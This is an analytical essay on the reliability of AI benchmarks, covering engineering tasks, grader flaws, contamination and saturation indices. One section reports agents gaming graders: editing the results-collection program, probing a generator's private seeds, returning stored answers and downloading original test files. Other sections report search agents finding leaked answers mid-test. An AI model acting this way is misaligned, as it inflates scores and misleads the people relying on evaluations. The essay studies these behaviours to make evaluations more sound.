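The same approach works for other kinds of output, although each needs its own checks. VerilogEval tests models on short pieces of hardware description code. Guo and colleagues' digital hardware tasks require larger modules, where the designer must trade speed against chip area and power. In one task, the model sets the control signals for a small processor. The prompt requires loading a value from memory to update the processor's condition codes, but o4-mini switched that update off. A later instruction that relied on the codes could then take the wrong branch.

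Strict output formats can make such tests harder than the engineering alone would. One of the analog tasks supplies a circuit with blanks for the transistor sizes, and a single misplaced dot at the start of a line earns an automatic zero. Formatting doesn't explain every analog failure, since o4-mini used only eight transistors in a different circuit that needs about 20. But the results don't show whether a zero came from a formatting error or a wrong circuit.

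DrafterBench, a civil engineering benchmark, tests revisions to technical drawings. A grader for this kind of task has to check that the requested change was made and that nothing else changed. CADBench tests CAD scripts, which can run without errors and still produce the wrong shape. FEABench and other tests of simulation set-up have a similar problem. A finite-element model, which divides an object into small pieces to calculate how it behaves, will usually run even if one of the supports is in the wrong place, so the grader needs a trusted result to compare with the model's output.

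### When the requirements and the grader don't match

In another EngDesign task, the model must choose the gear ratio, wheel diameter, battery capacity and mass of a small robot. The robot must reach 3 m/s, climb a 10° slope and cruise at 2.5 m/s for 30 minutes. The motor provides up to 0.3 N·m of torque at 4,000 revolutions per minute and is 80% efficient. o4-mini proposed a gear ratio of 8, wheels 15 cm across, a 10 Wh battery and a mass of 15 kg, which Guo and colleagues list as a failure.

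It isn't clear why. The climb takes about 2.08 N·m at the wheels, and the motor supplies 0.3 × 8 = 2.4 N·m. The top speed is 3.9 m/s, and half an hour of cruising uses less than 4 Wh. By these figures, the design meets all three requirements. The paper criticizes the model for including air resistance and slightly overstating the rolling resistance on the slope, but both make the design safer. The grader may have multiplied the torque by the motor's efficiency, which would leave only 1.92 N·m. The task doesn't call for this correction, and a motor's rated torque normally doesn't need it.

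The stated requirements are also too loose because they don't link the battery's capacity to the robot's mass. A 1 kg robot with a 1,000 Wh battery would meet them, although a lithium-ion battery of that capacity weighs around 5 kg. The introduction to the tank task specifies a controller that responds well to disturbances, but none of the four numerical requirements measures this directly.

The grading often leaves out cost too. In one structural task, the model chooses the diameter of a steel shaft so that it twists by no more than 0.05 radians. Doubling the diameter of a shaft that just meets the limit cuts the twist to a sixteenth but uses four times as much steel. A grader that checks only the twist would pass both shafts. *Frontier-Eng* avoids this problem in tasks where the score is weight or time, and some tests built from professional assignments combine safety and cost in one score.

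Both benchmarks also remove a difficult part of the job by giving the model a complete specification. Guo and colleagues had o4-mini check whether each prompt contained enough information, and asked contributors to fill any gaps. Chi and colleagues accepted only tasks that an agent could understand without outside resources. This makes the grading fair, since a model isn't penalized for failing to meet a requirement it had no way to infer, but the scores don't measure whether a model would detect a missing load or site condition. Yang and Wang observe that simulators in this type of benchmark don't usually test whether the stated facts are possible either.

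### Designs that suit the simulator

Optimisation pushes a design towards the limits of whatever the simulator models. In *Frontier-Eng*'s battery task, the language model chooses a series of charging currents that must keep the cell within limits on voltage, temperature and damage. In its best run, Claude Opus 4.6 replaced the cautious four-stage baseline with six stages and higher currents, citing unused voltage headroom. Chi and colleagues approvingly call the strategy "a calculated invasion of the safety margin".

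That is good engineering within the task, but the limits apply to a simplified model of one cell with fixed properties. Real cells differ from one another and change with age, and engineers leave margins partly to cover such differences. The researchers argue that an agent can't raise its score without improving the charging physics, but this is true only of the physics in the simulator.

*Frontier-Eng* has a second battery task that uses a more detailed simulator, and the models' rankings on the two tasks are almost uncorrelated (rank correlation 0.10). Opus 4.6 came second on the simple version and last on the detailed one. The models optimised a new design for each task and the scoring formulas differ, so this doesn't show that Opus 4.6's first design would fail in the more detailed simulator. With one run per model, some of the difference is also chance. Running the winning designs from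 the simple version through the more detailed simulator would be an easy and informative check.

Faults in a grader matter more when a search tries many designs. If one design in a hundred is bad but passes, a single attempt has a 1% chance of producing such a design, while a hundred independent attempts have a 63% chance of producing at least one. The search will keep that design if it scores high.

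### Exploits and unearned passes

A model can also raise its score by attacking the grading process. Chi and colleagues guard against this by making the evaluators read-only, running each design in an isolated folder and taking scores from the evaluator's own output. These precautions are sensible but leave gaps. In a task about a 284-member tower, for example, the evaluator calculates the weight itself but relies on the candidate program to report how many evaluations it used.

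GPT-5.4 got a perfect score of exactly 1 on a biology task that asks for predictions of protein levels in cells from their gene activity and compares them with measured values. Seven of the nine models never improved on the baseline of 0.547, and gpt-oss-120b reached 0.732. Biological measurements are noisy, so a perfect prediction would be very surprising. The evaluator downloads the correct values from a fixed web address, and the program may have obtained them, or the score may be calculated incorrectly. It isn't possible to tell which from the score alone, and the paper doesn't discuss the result.

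Someone has to read what an agent did to find out whether it exploited the benchmark. *OWE-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of long engineering tasks, includes an audit in which language models read every run and people then checked each suspected exploit against the agent's commands. The auditors counted an attempt only if the agent carried it out and its commands revealed the purpose. They included attempts that the system blocked. Examples include editing the program that collects results, trying out the private seeds of a problem generator and returning stored public answers by part name. The auditors excluded 11 borderline cases, such as one in which an agent made measurements with an edited copy of a checker, but published them so that others could disagree.

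An agent can pass a task it should have failed either by exploiting the test or because the grader missed a mistake. *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (2026) distinguishes the two in tests of software agents. In one case, an agent downloaded the original version of the test file it was supposed to write. In another, the agent put a file in the wrong place and passed anyway, with no sign that it had tried to fool the grader. Both passes inflate the score. Blocking access to the original file would prevent the first, and having the grader check the file's location would prevent the second.

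## Test questions in the training data

If a model was trained on a benchmark's answers, its replies may look the same as ones it worked out. Auditors also have no record of commands to read, as they do when an agent downloads the answers during a test. Sainz, Campos and colleagues (2023), in *NLP Evaluation in trouble*, called training on a benchmark's own test questions the worst kind of contamination and asked researchers to measure exposure for each benchmark separately. Measuring it has proved hard, partly because test questions can reach a model in several ways.

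### How the questions get in

The simplest way for test questions to enter training data is as exact copies. Developers collect training text from the web, and new benchmarks quickly spread to other repositories, forums and derived datasets, according to *LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant* (2026). Developers filter out copies but miss some. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) searched the published training data of the model Olmo 3 and found at least 49.5% of the ZebraLogic test, a set of logic puzzles on which the Olmo team had reported scores. The team has since fixed the error.

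Paraphrases are harder to filter. Spiesberger and colleagues also looked for "semantic duplicates", which are worded differently from a test question but so similar in content that learning to solve one is enough to solve the other. A program picked out the training texts closest in meaning to each question, and a language model judged whether they were duplicates. This method found at least one duplicate for 76% of the CodeForces programming contest problems and for every problem in MBPP, a set of short Python exercises. The MBPP figure is less alarming than it sounds, because any large collection of code is likely to contain solutions to exercises as basic as flattening a nested list.

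*TRUCE* (2024) points out that translated tests can leak through the English original. It also cites a review of benchmarking papers, which found that researchers in 42% of them may have leaked test data to OpenAI by entering it into GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 under terms that didn't rule out its use in training. This data totaled about 4.7 million samples from 263 benchmarks.

Worked solutions on homework-help or exam-preparation sites are probably the most likely route for engineering questions from textbooks and licensing exams to enter training data. Anthropic's April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview gives some evidence of this. The company found that a large share of the images from MMMU-Pro, a test of illustrated college-level questions, had entered its training data, mainly through textbooks, homework-help sites and document collections. It couldn't estimate how this affected the model's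 score, so it didn't publish the score.

An agent with web access can also find these pages during the test. In *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave Google's Gemini Deep Research 100 questions from MedQA, a test drawn from the US medical licensing exam. For 60 of them, it opened a page containing both the question and the answer. Another agent, Tongyi Deep Research, came across the answers to nearly a quarter of the questions in MedMCQA, an older exam-based test. In one run, it found an answer on the homework-help site Chegg and abandoned its own reasoning. All six tests in the study were medical, but engineering questions appear on the same kinds of site.

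### The arithmetic of inflation

Suppose a share $c$ of the questions has leaked. If a model answers a fraction $b$ of the leaked questions correctly and would have answered a fraction $a$ of all the questions without the leak, its expected score is

$$S = (1-c)\,a + c\,b$$

If 20% of the questions have leaked and a model always answers those correctly, a model with a true accuracy of 60% scores 0.8 × 60 + 0.2 × 100 = 68%. That puts it ahead of an uncontaminated model with a true accuracy of 65%. The inflation is $c(b-a)$, where $c$ is the share of questions leaked, $b$ is the accuracy on those questions and $a$ is the true accuracy, so it shrinks as true accuracy rises. The same leak adds only one point to the score of a model with a true accuracy of 95%.

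A high leakage rate can have little effect on the score if the model already answers most questions correctly. Without web search, Gemini Deep Research got 97% of the MedQA questions right, leaving 3 points to gain. If the leaked questions were as hard as the others, a 60% leak could add at most 0.6 × 3 = 1.8 points. With search, the model got 99%, and some of that gain may have come from legitimate sources.

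The largest score inflation Wang and colleagues report is 4%, on 149 biology and chemistry questions from HLE. This appears to be the difference between Tongyi's overall score of 24.8% and its score of 20.8% on questions where the search results contained no suspicious links. But their detector found exposed answers for only three of the 149 questions, which could add at most two points to the overall score. The rest of the difference may come from the fact that the two scores cover different sets of questions.

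### Detecting leaks from text and probabilities

The oldest detection method looks for long sequences of words shared by a test question and the training data. It needs access to the training data, which few developers publish, and it misses paraphrases. Spiesberger and colleagues ran several developers' published filters on the duplicates they had found. OpenAI's rule for GPT-3, which looks for 13 matching words in a row, would have removed 6.1% of the CodeForces duplicates. The best single filter removed 6.5%, and all the filters together removed 10.9% for CodeForces and 0.6% for MBPP.

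Without the training data, an auditor has to infer exposure from the model's behaviour. Some methods use the probability that the model assigns to each token (a word or part of a word) in the question. Min-K% Prob, as *The Emperor's New Clothes in Benchmarking?* (2025) describes it, takes the K% of tokens that the model found least likely and averages the logarithms of their probabilities:

$$\text{Min-K\%}(x) = \frac{1}{|E|}\sum_{x_i \in E} \log p(x_i \mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1})$$

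Here $E$ is the set of least likely tokens. In a ten-token question with K = 20, $E$ contains two tokens. If their probabilities are 0.01 and 0.05, the score is about −3.8. If the model was trained on the question, those probabilities might rise to 0.2 and 0.3, raising the score to about −1.4. But predictable text also gets a high score, and textbook problems are full of standard phrases. *Does Data Contamination Detection Work (Well) for LLMs?* tested three of the assumptions behind such methods on data used to train language models and found the methods could do about as badly as random guessing.

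Pooling evidence from many questions should help, but it requires a suitable comparison. Zarzecki, Dubiński and Cygert (2026), in *The Reliability Gap in Benchmark Auditing*, tested three pooled methods on 25 models, and only 201 of 335 verdicts (60%) were correct. LLM Dataset Inference compares the test with similar questions known to be absent from the model's training data. It got 28 of 32 verdicts right in the most favourable trial, but in less favourable ones it flagged ordinary differences between the two sets as contamination. Post-Hoc Dataset Inference generates its own comparison text and needs more data than most benchmarks contain. CoDeC checks whether adding other items from the same dataset to the prompt lowers the model's confidence, which suggests that it was trained on the material. In the 32-verdict trial, CoDeC flagged every dataset, including the half that the models had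 not been trained on.

A negative result can also mean that the benchmark was too small. Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2026), in *When Is Benchmark Contamination Detectable?*, give an approximate formula for the smallest leak that an audit of $m$ questions can reliably detect:

$$\alpha_{\min} \approx \frac{2.486}{e\sqrt{m}}$$

The detector's strength, $e$, is the difference between its average scores for seen and unseen questions, divided by the standard deviation for unseen ones. The constant corresponds to an 80% chance of detecting the leak and a 5% chance of a false alarm. With $e$ at 0.5, a value chosen for illustration, an audit of GPQA Diamond's 198 questions would miss most leaks smaller than about 35%. For EngDesign's 101 tasks, the threshold would be about 49%. Detecting the 20% leak in the earlier example would take roughly 620 questions. These figures are rough because sample sizes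 calculated this way proved unreliable in all nine trials that passed the researchers' validity checks. Still, a finding of "no evidence of contamination" is only weak evidence that a small engineering benchmark is uncontaminated.

Nourbakhsh and colleagues reviewed 55 studies in *Are LLM Benchmarks Already Contaminated?* (2026). They concluded that no method is consistently reliable across types of contamination, levels of access to the model and stages of training, according to Landgrebe and Smith's *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026).

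### The March 2026 audit of MMLU

Combining several weak methods might produce stronger evidence. Reddy and Karmakar (2026) tried this in *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* with three experiments on MMLU. They tested six models, including GPT-4o, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-235B, most of which were well behind the leading models by then.

The first experiment was a web search for nine questions from each of MMLU's 57 subjects. A question counted as contaminated if the top five results contained the correct answer and more than 30% of the question's eight-word sequences. The overall rate was 13.8%. Electrical engineering, MMLU's only engineering subject, had a rate of 44.4%, but that is four of nine questions, with a 95% interval of about 20% to 72%. A question can also be on the web without being in a model's training data.

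Reddy and Karmakar estimate that contamination raised scores in science and technology subjects by 5.4 points. They calculated this by multiplying the reported accuracy by the contamination rate and a fixed factor of 0.4. They did not measure the effect, for example by comparing the models' scores on flagged and unflagged questions.

For the second experiment, GPT-4o reworded 100 questions from six subjects, none of them in engineering. Average accuracy fell from 61.5% on the originals to 56.4% on paraphrases and 54.5% on versions that described key terms without naming them. The drop from the originals to the versions with described terms is 7.0 points, but the paper's breakdown by subject gives an average of 11.5 for the same comparison, and the paper doesn't explain the difference. Describing a term indirectly can also make a question harder for someone who has never seen the original.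 GPT-4o did 8.9 points better on the paraphrases, perhaps because it had written them.

The third experiment hid part of each question, and the models had to fill it in. In one version, the model was given the correct answer and had to supply a missing wrong option. In the other, it had to supply a missing word from the question. On average, the models triggered the memorisation test on 72.5% of questions. Reddy and Karmakar compare this with the odds of picking the right word at random from the whole vocabulary, but anyone who knows some engineering can complete "a beam carries a uniformly distributed ___" without having seen the question. Exact recall of a wrong option, which happened 14.2% of the time, is better evidence but not conclusive, since a model can guess the missing number in a list such as 10, 20, ___ and 40.

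DeepSeek-R1 never reproduced a missing word or option exactly, but it produced at least half the words of the missing option 76.6% of the time. The paper treats this as a special kind of memory, but a simpler explanation is that the grader marked the model's whole reply, including its reasoning. A long reply would never match a single word exactly but would often contain half the words of a short option. R1's accuracy of 29.2% on the original questions, barely above guessing, also suggests a problem with reading its answers.

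The audit is good evidence that many MMLU questions are easy to find online and that some models have memorized a few of them almost exactly. It doesn't reliably measure how much this raises the models' scores.

### New questions, altered questions and dates

A more direct test is to give the model new questions of the same kind. In 2024, researchers at Scale AI wrote GSM1k, a set of grade-school problems designed to match GSM8K. Some models did clearly worse on the new set, but the leading models of the time showed little sign of a drop.

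Anthropic found most of the question-and-answer pairs from CharXiv, a test about scientific charts, in its training data. It then altered 100 of the questions by hand, for example by asking for the second-lowest line on a chart instead of the second-highest. Claude Mythos Preview, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 Pro all scored higher on the altered questions than on the originals, so remembered answers probably weren't helping them much. Mythos Preview scored 97.6% and GPT-5.4 scored 95.2% on the 2026 US mathematical olympiad, which took place after Mythos Preview's training data ended. The olympiad has only six problems. Two of the three models that judged the solutions were Anthropic's own, but the third found no fault in 58 of Mythos Preview's 60 solutions.

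*Identifying Data Contamination in LLMs* (2025), a thesis on mathematics questions, likewise found modest gains from contamination at some difficulty levels and concluded that contamination was unlikely to be the main cause of recent progress.

Spiesberger and colleagues found much larger effects when they contaminated the training data themselves. They trained Olmo 3 on duplicates of half of a benchmark's questions and then tested it on both halves. The table shows the change in accuracy in percentage points.

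| Benchmark | Type of duplicate | Questions with duplicates in training | Other questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| MuSR (long reasoning problems) | Exact or reworded | about +20 | about +20 |
| ZebraLogic | Exact | +11.5 | +6.5 |
| MBPP | Exact | +17 | +9 |
| MBPP | Reworded | +2 | +7 |

The last column shows a weakness in comparisons with altered questions. If training on some of a benchmark's questions helps equally with the rest, a model will also do well on altered versions, and the comparison won't detect the training. The CharXiv result is therefore evidence against remembered answers, but it doesn't rule out practice on very similar questions.

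The size of these gains also depends on the share of duplicates in the training data. The researchers estimated that about four in 10,000 training items are semantic duplicates of test questions. At that rate, accuracy on unseen MuSR questions still rose by 10–11 points. But they found no MuSR duplicates in the real training data they searched, so although the experiment shows that contamination can raise a small model's accuracy, it doesn't measure the effect on any published score.

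Testers can also compare a model's scores on questions published before and after its training data ends. LiveCodeBench records the release date of each programming contest problem for this purpose. Lower scores on newer problems suggest contamination, although, as with StackEval, the newer problems may just be harder. In engineering, a recent date is weaker evidence that a question was not in the training data, because a beam problem written this year may be almost identical to one from a 1960s textbook.

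### SWE-bench Verified

The most thoroughly examined case is SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 bug reports from public software projects. The fixes for these bugs are also public. OpenAI released the benchmark in 2024 and stopped reporting scores on it in February 2026. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives faulty tests and contamination as the reasons.

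OpenAI had at least six software engineers review each of 138 problems that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. They found serious faults in 82 of the problems (59.4%). Some tests required details missing from the bug report. One test imported a function called `get_annotation`, so a working repair that used any other name failed. In another problem, the bug report described one bug, but the tests covered three.

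To check whether models had trained on the test problems, OpenAI had GPT-5 question three models about each problem for up to 15 turns. GPT-5 was given the official fix, and a separate model checked that it hadn't revealed too much. Gemini 3 Flash reproduced the exact code change when given only a problem's identifier. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a programmer's comment word for word, and GPT-5.2 reproduced another fix from a short hint. OpenAI published examples but not how often each model reproduced such material, so the exercise shows that the models had been exposed to test problems but doesn't measure how much this raised their scores.

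The two faults make each other worse, because a model that has memorized the official repair can meet a requirement that the bug report leaves out. In one Django task, the tests expected a parameter called `edit_only`, and GPT-5.2's reasoning included the fact that a later version of Django had introduced it. If all 82 faulty problems were impossible to solve without such knowledge, an uncontaminated model could score at most 83.6%. Two months later, Anthropic reported 93.9% for Claude Mythos Preview, so it passed at least about 50 of the 82. Memorization does not necessarily explain all of these passes, since some of the problems may have been difficult rather than impossible, and a strong model can sometimes guess a project's conventions.

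Anthropic argues in its system card that memorisation doesn't explain Mythos Preview's improvement. A Claude-based auditor compared every model's repairs with the official ones and estimated how likely each was to be memorised. Anthropic then removed every problem for which any model's repair looked memorised. At its reference setting, this removed 8–15% of the problems from each of three versions of SWE-bench and reduced Mythos Preview's lead over Claude Opus 4.6 by at most 3.5 points. The lead on SWE-bench Verified had been 13.1 points.

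This is good evidence that Mythos Preview is better at programming than Opus 4.6, but weaker evidence that the 93.9% score is accurate. Both models come from the same company and probably learned from much of the same code, so exposure to the test questions could raise both scores without changing the gap much. Anthropic also reports gains on private tests, which supports its case, though outsiders can't check them.

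OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement. Its probes had found fewer and milder signs of contamination on that benchmark. Leading models' pass rate on the public part rose from 23.3% to 80.3% over eight months, beginning before the recommendation. In July 2026, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimated that about 30% of the public tasks were also broken and withdrew the recommendation. An automated review found 200 broken tasks out of 731, and human engineers found 249.

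OpenAI isn't a neutral party. The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark* notes that a contaminated test can inflate the scores of a company's rivals, which may give the company reason to want it retired. But OpenAI published specific faults that anyone can check, and its own model was among those that had memorized the answers.

### What the remedies cost

The most obvious protection is to keep the test private, as Google does with part of its engineering benchmark. But outsiders can't audit private questions, including the ones HLE hasn't published. Engineers found the faults in SWE-bench because they could read the tests. A private benchmark with 30% broken tasks could go on producing plausible scores for years. Privacy can also fail, because whoever runs a model usually sees the questions that testers send it. A benchmark's owner can reduce these problems by letting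 independent engineers inspect the questions under a confidentiality agreement, publishing questions when it retires them, and getting model providers to promise not to keep the prompts.

A test that is regularly renewed can stay open to inspection. LiveBench replaces its questions over time, and LiveCodeBench adds new contest problems. Renewal has to continue indefinitely because, as *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) observes, a test that is uncontaminated now may appear in a later web crawl. It also makes scores harder to compare over time, since a model may score lower only because the latest questions are harder. Programming contests supply new problems with tests for free, but engineering has no equivalent source, so specialists would have to write and check each new set.

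Rewriting existing questions takes less work than writing new ones. *LastingBench* (2025) replaces leaked facts in reading passages with invented ones, so that a remembered answer becomes wrong. This works for details that can be changed freely, such as a load or a material, but not for a law of mechanics. Rewriting can also change a question's difficulty, as it may have in EngiBench.

For calculation questions, the best compromise is probably to generate problems from templates. The test's owner can publish the template and solver for others to check, then draw new numbers for each official run. EngTrace's templates could work this way. A model can't pass by memorising numerical answers, but it can still become familiar with the template. This method also isn't much use for questions about professional judgement.

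Agents that search the web need separate precautions. For its HLE runs with web search, Anthropic blocked sites known to discuss the test, used a model to look for leaked answers in the transcripts, and marked the affected answers wrong. It used a more informative method on BrowseComp, a web research test, according to its system card for Claude Opus 4.6. After finding 11 unintended solutions, Anthropic blocked the pages responsible and reran those problems. The model still solved eight, and its score fell from 86.81% to 86.57%. Marking all 11 wrong would have underestimated the model's ability. Wang and colleagues prefer to give every agent the same closed collection of documents, which is fairer but doesn't test how well an agent searches the open web.

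### Where learning ends and leakage begins

Engineers learn legitimately from textbooks, worked examples and past exam papers, and a model that has read the same material has also learned something useful. An exercise on one cantilever counts as a semantic duplicate of a test question on another with different dimensions, but teachers set such exercises so that students learn to solve similar problems.

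Exposure becomes leakage when it raises the score without a matching rise in the ability it is meant to measure. For example, memorizing that the answer to a cantilever question is 12.4 mm doesn't help a model calculate the deflection of other cantilevers, as learning the method would. Practice on close copies of test questions falls between memorizing the answers and learning the method. Spiesberger and colleagues found that their gains mostly didn't carry over to related benchmarks, which suggests that the models had learned the test more than the subject. However, their comparison tests were weak. Olmo 3 scored close to chance on one, and the test paired with the logic puzzles was about science.

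Whether training on similar problems is legitimate depends on what the test is meant to measure. If it is meant to show only that a model can solve standard cantilever problems, training on thousands of them is legitimate preparation, provided that the test questions themselves are excluded. If it is meant to show that the model can analyse an unfamiliar structure, the same training could make the score misleading.

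The same distinction applies to agents that search the web. An agent that looks up the deflection limit in a building code is doing what an engineer would do, but one that finds the worked solution to the test question is not. The distinction is less clear in some cases, such as PubMedQA, whose questions come from PubMed abstracts. Valyu Deep Research, an agent that searches curated sources such as PubMed, had a leakage rate of 78% on PubMedQA but found no leaked answers on MedQA. Finding the right paper is a research skill, but PubMedQA was designed to test whether a model could interpret the evidence, and the abstract may already state the conclusion.

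## When top scores stop separating models

A test can have sound answer keys and no leaked questions and still be unable to show which leading model is best. Researchers call this saturation, but they use the word for three different situations:

- The best scores are close to 100%, so there is little left to gain.
- The best scores are close to the limit set by wrong answer keys, as when a model scores 93% on MMLU.
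- The leading models' scores differ by less than the error in them, however high or low they are.

A test with enough questions can still separate models that score near the maximum. On a 10,000-question test, the gap between scores of 98% and 99% is almost six standard errors. On a test with 101 tasks, such as EngDesign, two models scoring around 50% have to differ by about 14 points before sampling error becomes an unlikely explanation. Small engineering benchmarks can therefore stop separating models while half of their tasks are still unsolved.

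### An index for 60 benchmarks

In *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues measured saturation in 60 text-based benchmarks and recorded 14 properties of each, such as its age and who wrote the questions. None of the 60 is devoted to civil, mechanical, electrical or chemical engineering. Their index compares the best score, $s_1$, with the fifth-best, $s_k$, on a test of $n$ questions:

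$$SE=\sqrt{\frac{s_1(1-s_1)+s_k(1-s_k)}{n^a}},\qquad R=\frac{s_1-s_k}{SE},\qquad S=e^{-R^2}$$

$R$ is the gap between the two models' scores, measured in standard errors. If the gap is small compared with the error, $S$ is close to 1. The researchers call saturation high when $S$ is at least 0.7, and 29 of the 60 benchmarks reached that level.

Their definition of saturation also requires scores to be near a ceiling. If the leading models' scores are too close to separate but well below the ceiling, the researchers call it stagnation. But their index doesn't distinguish between the two, because it uses the best score so far as the ceiling. LiveBench has an index of 0.99, although its top five models scored only around 79%, within 1.09 points of each other.

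The index also doesn't explain why scores have converged, as *Auditing MCQA Benchmarks through Probability Landscapes* (2026) points out. In *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models*, Majumdar (2026) offers one clue by sorting the benchmarks by type of task. Top scores were near 100% on saturated mathematics tests but levelled off far lower on most writing tests. He argues that some prompts leave out information that determines the right answer, so no model can do better. An engineering example is the HLE fatigue question that didn't state its number of cycles.

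### What the 60 benchmarks had in common

The share of benchmarks that were saturated rose with age, from 42.9% of those less than two years old to 54.5% of those more than five years old. This trend wasn't statistically significant on its own, but age was one of the two most consistent predictors of saturation when the researchers analysed all the properties together.

The other was test size, with larger tests less saturated. This is partly built into the index, because its formula includes the number of questions, $n$. If two tests have identical top scores, the one with more questions always gets the lower index.

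Tests curated by experts were less saturated than others of similar age, but the types of test differed so much in age that the researchers couldn't fully separate the effect of curation from that of age. Multilingual tests also looked more durable until the researchers accounted for those tests being 16 months younger on average. Open-ended questions had no clear advantage over multiple choice.

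The study found no sign that keeping a test private delays saturation, but only four of the 60 tests were private, so it could easily have missed a real benefit. Even a private test will saturate if models get better at the task.

### MATH-500 under two standard errors

The exponent $a$ in the formula matters more than any of these properties. The usual standard error has $a=1$. The study uses $a=0.5$, which replaces the number of questions with its square root, so a test with 500 questions counts as if it had about 22.

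On MATH-500, a set of 500 competition-style mathematics problems, the best score was 99.2% and the fifth-best 98.2%. The numerator is therefore 0.992 × 0.008 + 0.982 × 0.018, or 0.0256. Dividing by √500 and taking the square root gives a standard error of 0.0338. The one-point gap is then 0.30 standard errors and the index is 0.92, or "very high" on the study's scale. With $a=1$, the divisor is 500 instead of √500, so the standard error falls to 0.0072, the gap becomes 1.4 standard errors and the index drops to 0.14, or "low".

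The same calculation for all five benchmarks that the study works through in detail gives:

| Benchmark | Questions | Gap, first to fifth | R (a = 0.5) | S (a = 0.5) | R (a = 1) | S (a = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiveBench | 1,000 | 1.1 points | 0.11 | 0.99 | 0.60 | 0.70 |
| MATH-500 | 500 | 1.0 | 0.30 | 0.92 | 1.40 | 0.14 |
| LiveCodeBench | 1,000 | 3.9 | 0.51 | 0.77 | 2.88 | below 0.001 |
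| TruthfulQA | 817 | 6.7 | 0.78 | 0.55 | 4.15 | below 0.001 |
| HLE | 2,500 | 11.4 | 1.23 | 0.22 | 8.70 | below 0.001 |

Akhtar and colleagues chose 0.5 because benchmarks range from a few dozen questions to several hundred thousand. They argue that using the full number of questions would give the largest tests "artificially low saturation estimates". But the formula treats each benchmark separately, so a huge test can't distort the result for a small one. A large test's small sampling error isn't artificial either, since reducing that error is the main reason to write more questions.

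A better argument for a larger standard error is that leaderboards combine scores from different prompts and harnesses, and questions often overlap in content. Neither problem goes away as a test grows. But the right correction would be to estimate that extra error for each benchmark. Taking the square root of $n$ is arbitrary and penalises large tests most.

Choosing $a=0.5$ also means that none of the five benchmarks passes the study's own test, which treats two models as different only if $R$ is above 1.96. Even HLE fails, where the first and fifth models were 11.4 points apart on 2,500 questions, a gap of almost nine standard errors by the usual formula.

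Setting $a$ to 1 and keeping the same labels wouldn't work either. The highest and lowest of five noisy scores always differ somewhat, so five equally good models with independent errors would have an average $R$ of about 1.6. That corresponds to an index of around 0.07, which the study would label "low" saturation. MATH-500's $R$ of 1.4 is no larger than chance would produce, so the study is right that the test no longer separates the leaders, but the 0.92 doesn't measure how certain that conclusion is.

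The claim that nearly half of benchmarks are saturated is much less secure. When the researchers tried $a=1$, only 18.3% of the benchmarks kept their label. The order from most to least saturated hardly changed, with a rank correlation of 0.92. The index is therefore useful for comparing benchmarks, but the number it labels "saturated" depends heavily on the choice of $a$, which is weakly justified.

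### HLE since the study

The top scores on HLE, the test by Phan and colleagues, have since risen and moved closer together. Artificial Analysis lists Claude Fable 5 first at 55.5% and Claude Opus 5 second at 54.9%. The standard error of that difference is about 1.4 points, so the two are tied. This shows that a test can fail to separate the top two models even when both miss over 40% of the marks, and wrong answer keys can't account for all of those missed marks. However, both models come from Anthropic, and a tie for first place doesn't mean that the whole top five has converged.

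### The cost of marking pass or fail

Dong, Zhan and Hu (2026) argue in *Agent Benchmarks Stop Ranking Before They Run Out of Tasks* that saturation often results from the scoring rather than the questions, though test designers usually respond by writing harder questions. They rescored published runs from eight agent benchmarks, most of which cover programming or data science. An agent may work for hours on a task, but most benchmarks record only a pass or a fail.

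A few hundred pass-or-fail results carry too little information to separate similar agents. *Coding Agents Have Converged* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) examined the public SWE-bench Verified leaderboard, where the top two entries had each solved 396 of the 500 problems. The top ten had all solved the same 285 problems and all failed another 51, which left 164 that could help to rank them. Among the top thirty, a problem-by-problem comparison couldn't separate any of the 29 pairs of adjacent entries.

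Faulty tests add more noise. Neighbouring agents near the top of the ranking are typically 0.2 to 0.4 points apart, while 17.7% of the median agent's passing repairs fail stricter tests. Dong and colleagues found that correcting the results reversed the order of 8 of 18 neighbouring pairs, about as many as deleting the same share of passes at random. The correction also reduced the leading group from 23 agents to five, so better tests can identify a leading group even when they can't rank its members.

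Pass-or-fail scoring also hides how far a model exceeds the pass mark. ALE-Bench has 40 programming contests in which each solution earns a score. Dong and colleagues used those scores to divide the top ten models into three statistically distinct groups. When they counted only whether a model beat the median human contestant, all ten fell into one group. Raising the pass mark to the winning human score split the newest models into two groups, but 89% of the older models then scored zero on every task.

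### A graded score for a bracket

Dong and colleagues propose keeping pass or fail for the hard constraints and grading everything else. Their example is a bracket that must carry a load and should otherwise be as light as possible. If $J$ is the weight of the design, $J_{base}$ that of a simple starting design and $J_{ref}$ that of a strong expert design, the score is

$$s = G\cdot\min\left(3,\ \max\left(0,\ \frac{\log(J/J_{base})}{\log(J_{ref}/J_{base})}\right)\right)$$

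$G$ is 1 if the bracket carries the load and 0 if it doesn't. Suppose the starting design weighs 10 kg and the expert's weighs 5 kg:

| Bracket | Carries the load | Pass or fail at 5 kg | Graded score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 kg | Yes | Fail | 0.32 |
| 5 kg | Yes | Pass | 1.00 |
| 4 kg | Yes | Pass | 1.32 |
| 2.5 kg | Yes | Pass | 2.00 |
| 2 kg | No | Fail | 0 |

The logarithm gives equal credit for equal proportional savings, so going from 10 kg to 5 kg earns the same as going from 5 kg to 2.5 kg. The choice of units doesn't affect the score. The cap of 3 stops one task from dominating the average.

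The evidence for this method is strongest on ALE-Bench, where it restored the three groups. It also raised the number of groups from two to three on AlgoTune, which tests how well models speed up numerical programs. It made no difference on SWE-fficiency, another test of speeding up code. On MLE-bench, which uses data science competitions, it separated the leaders less well than pass-or-fail scoring did. Dong and colleagues conclude that credit for beating the reference helps mainly when many runs already beat it.

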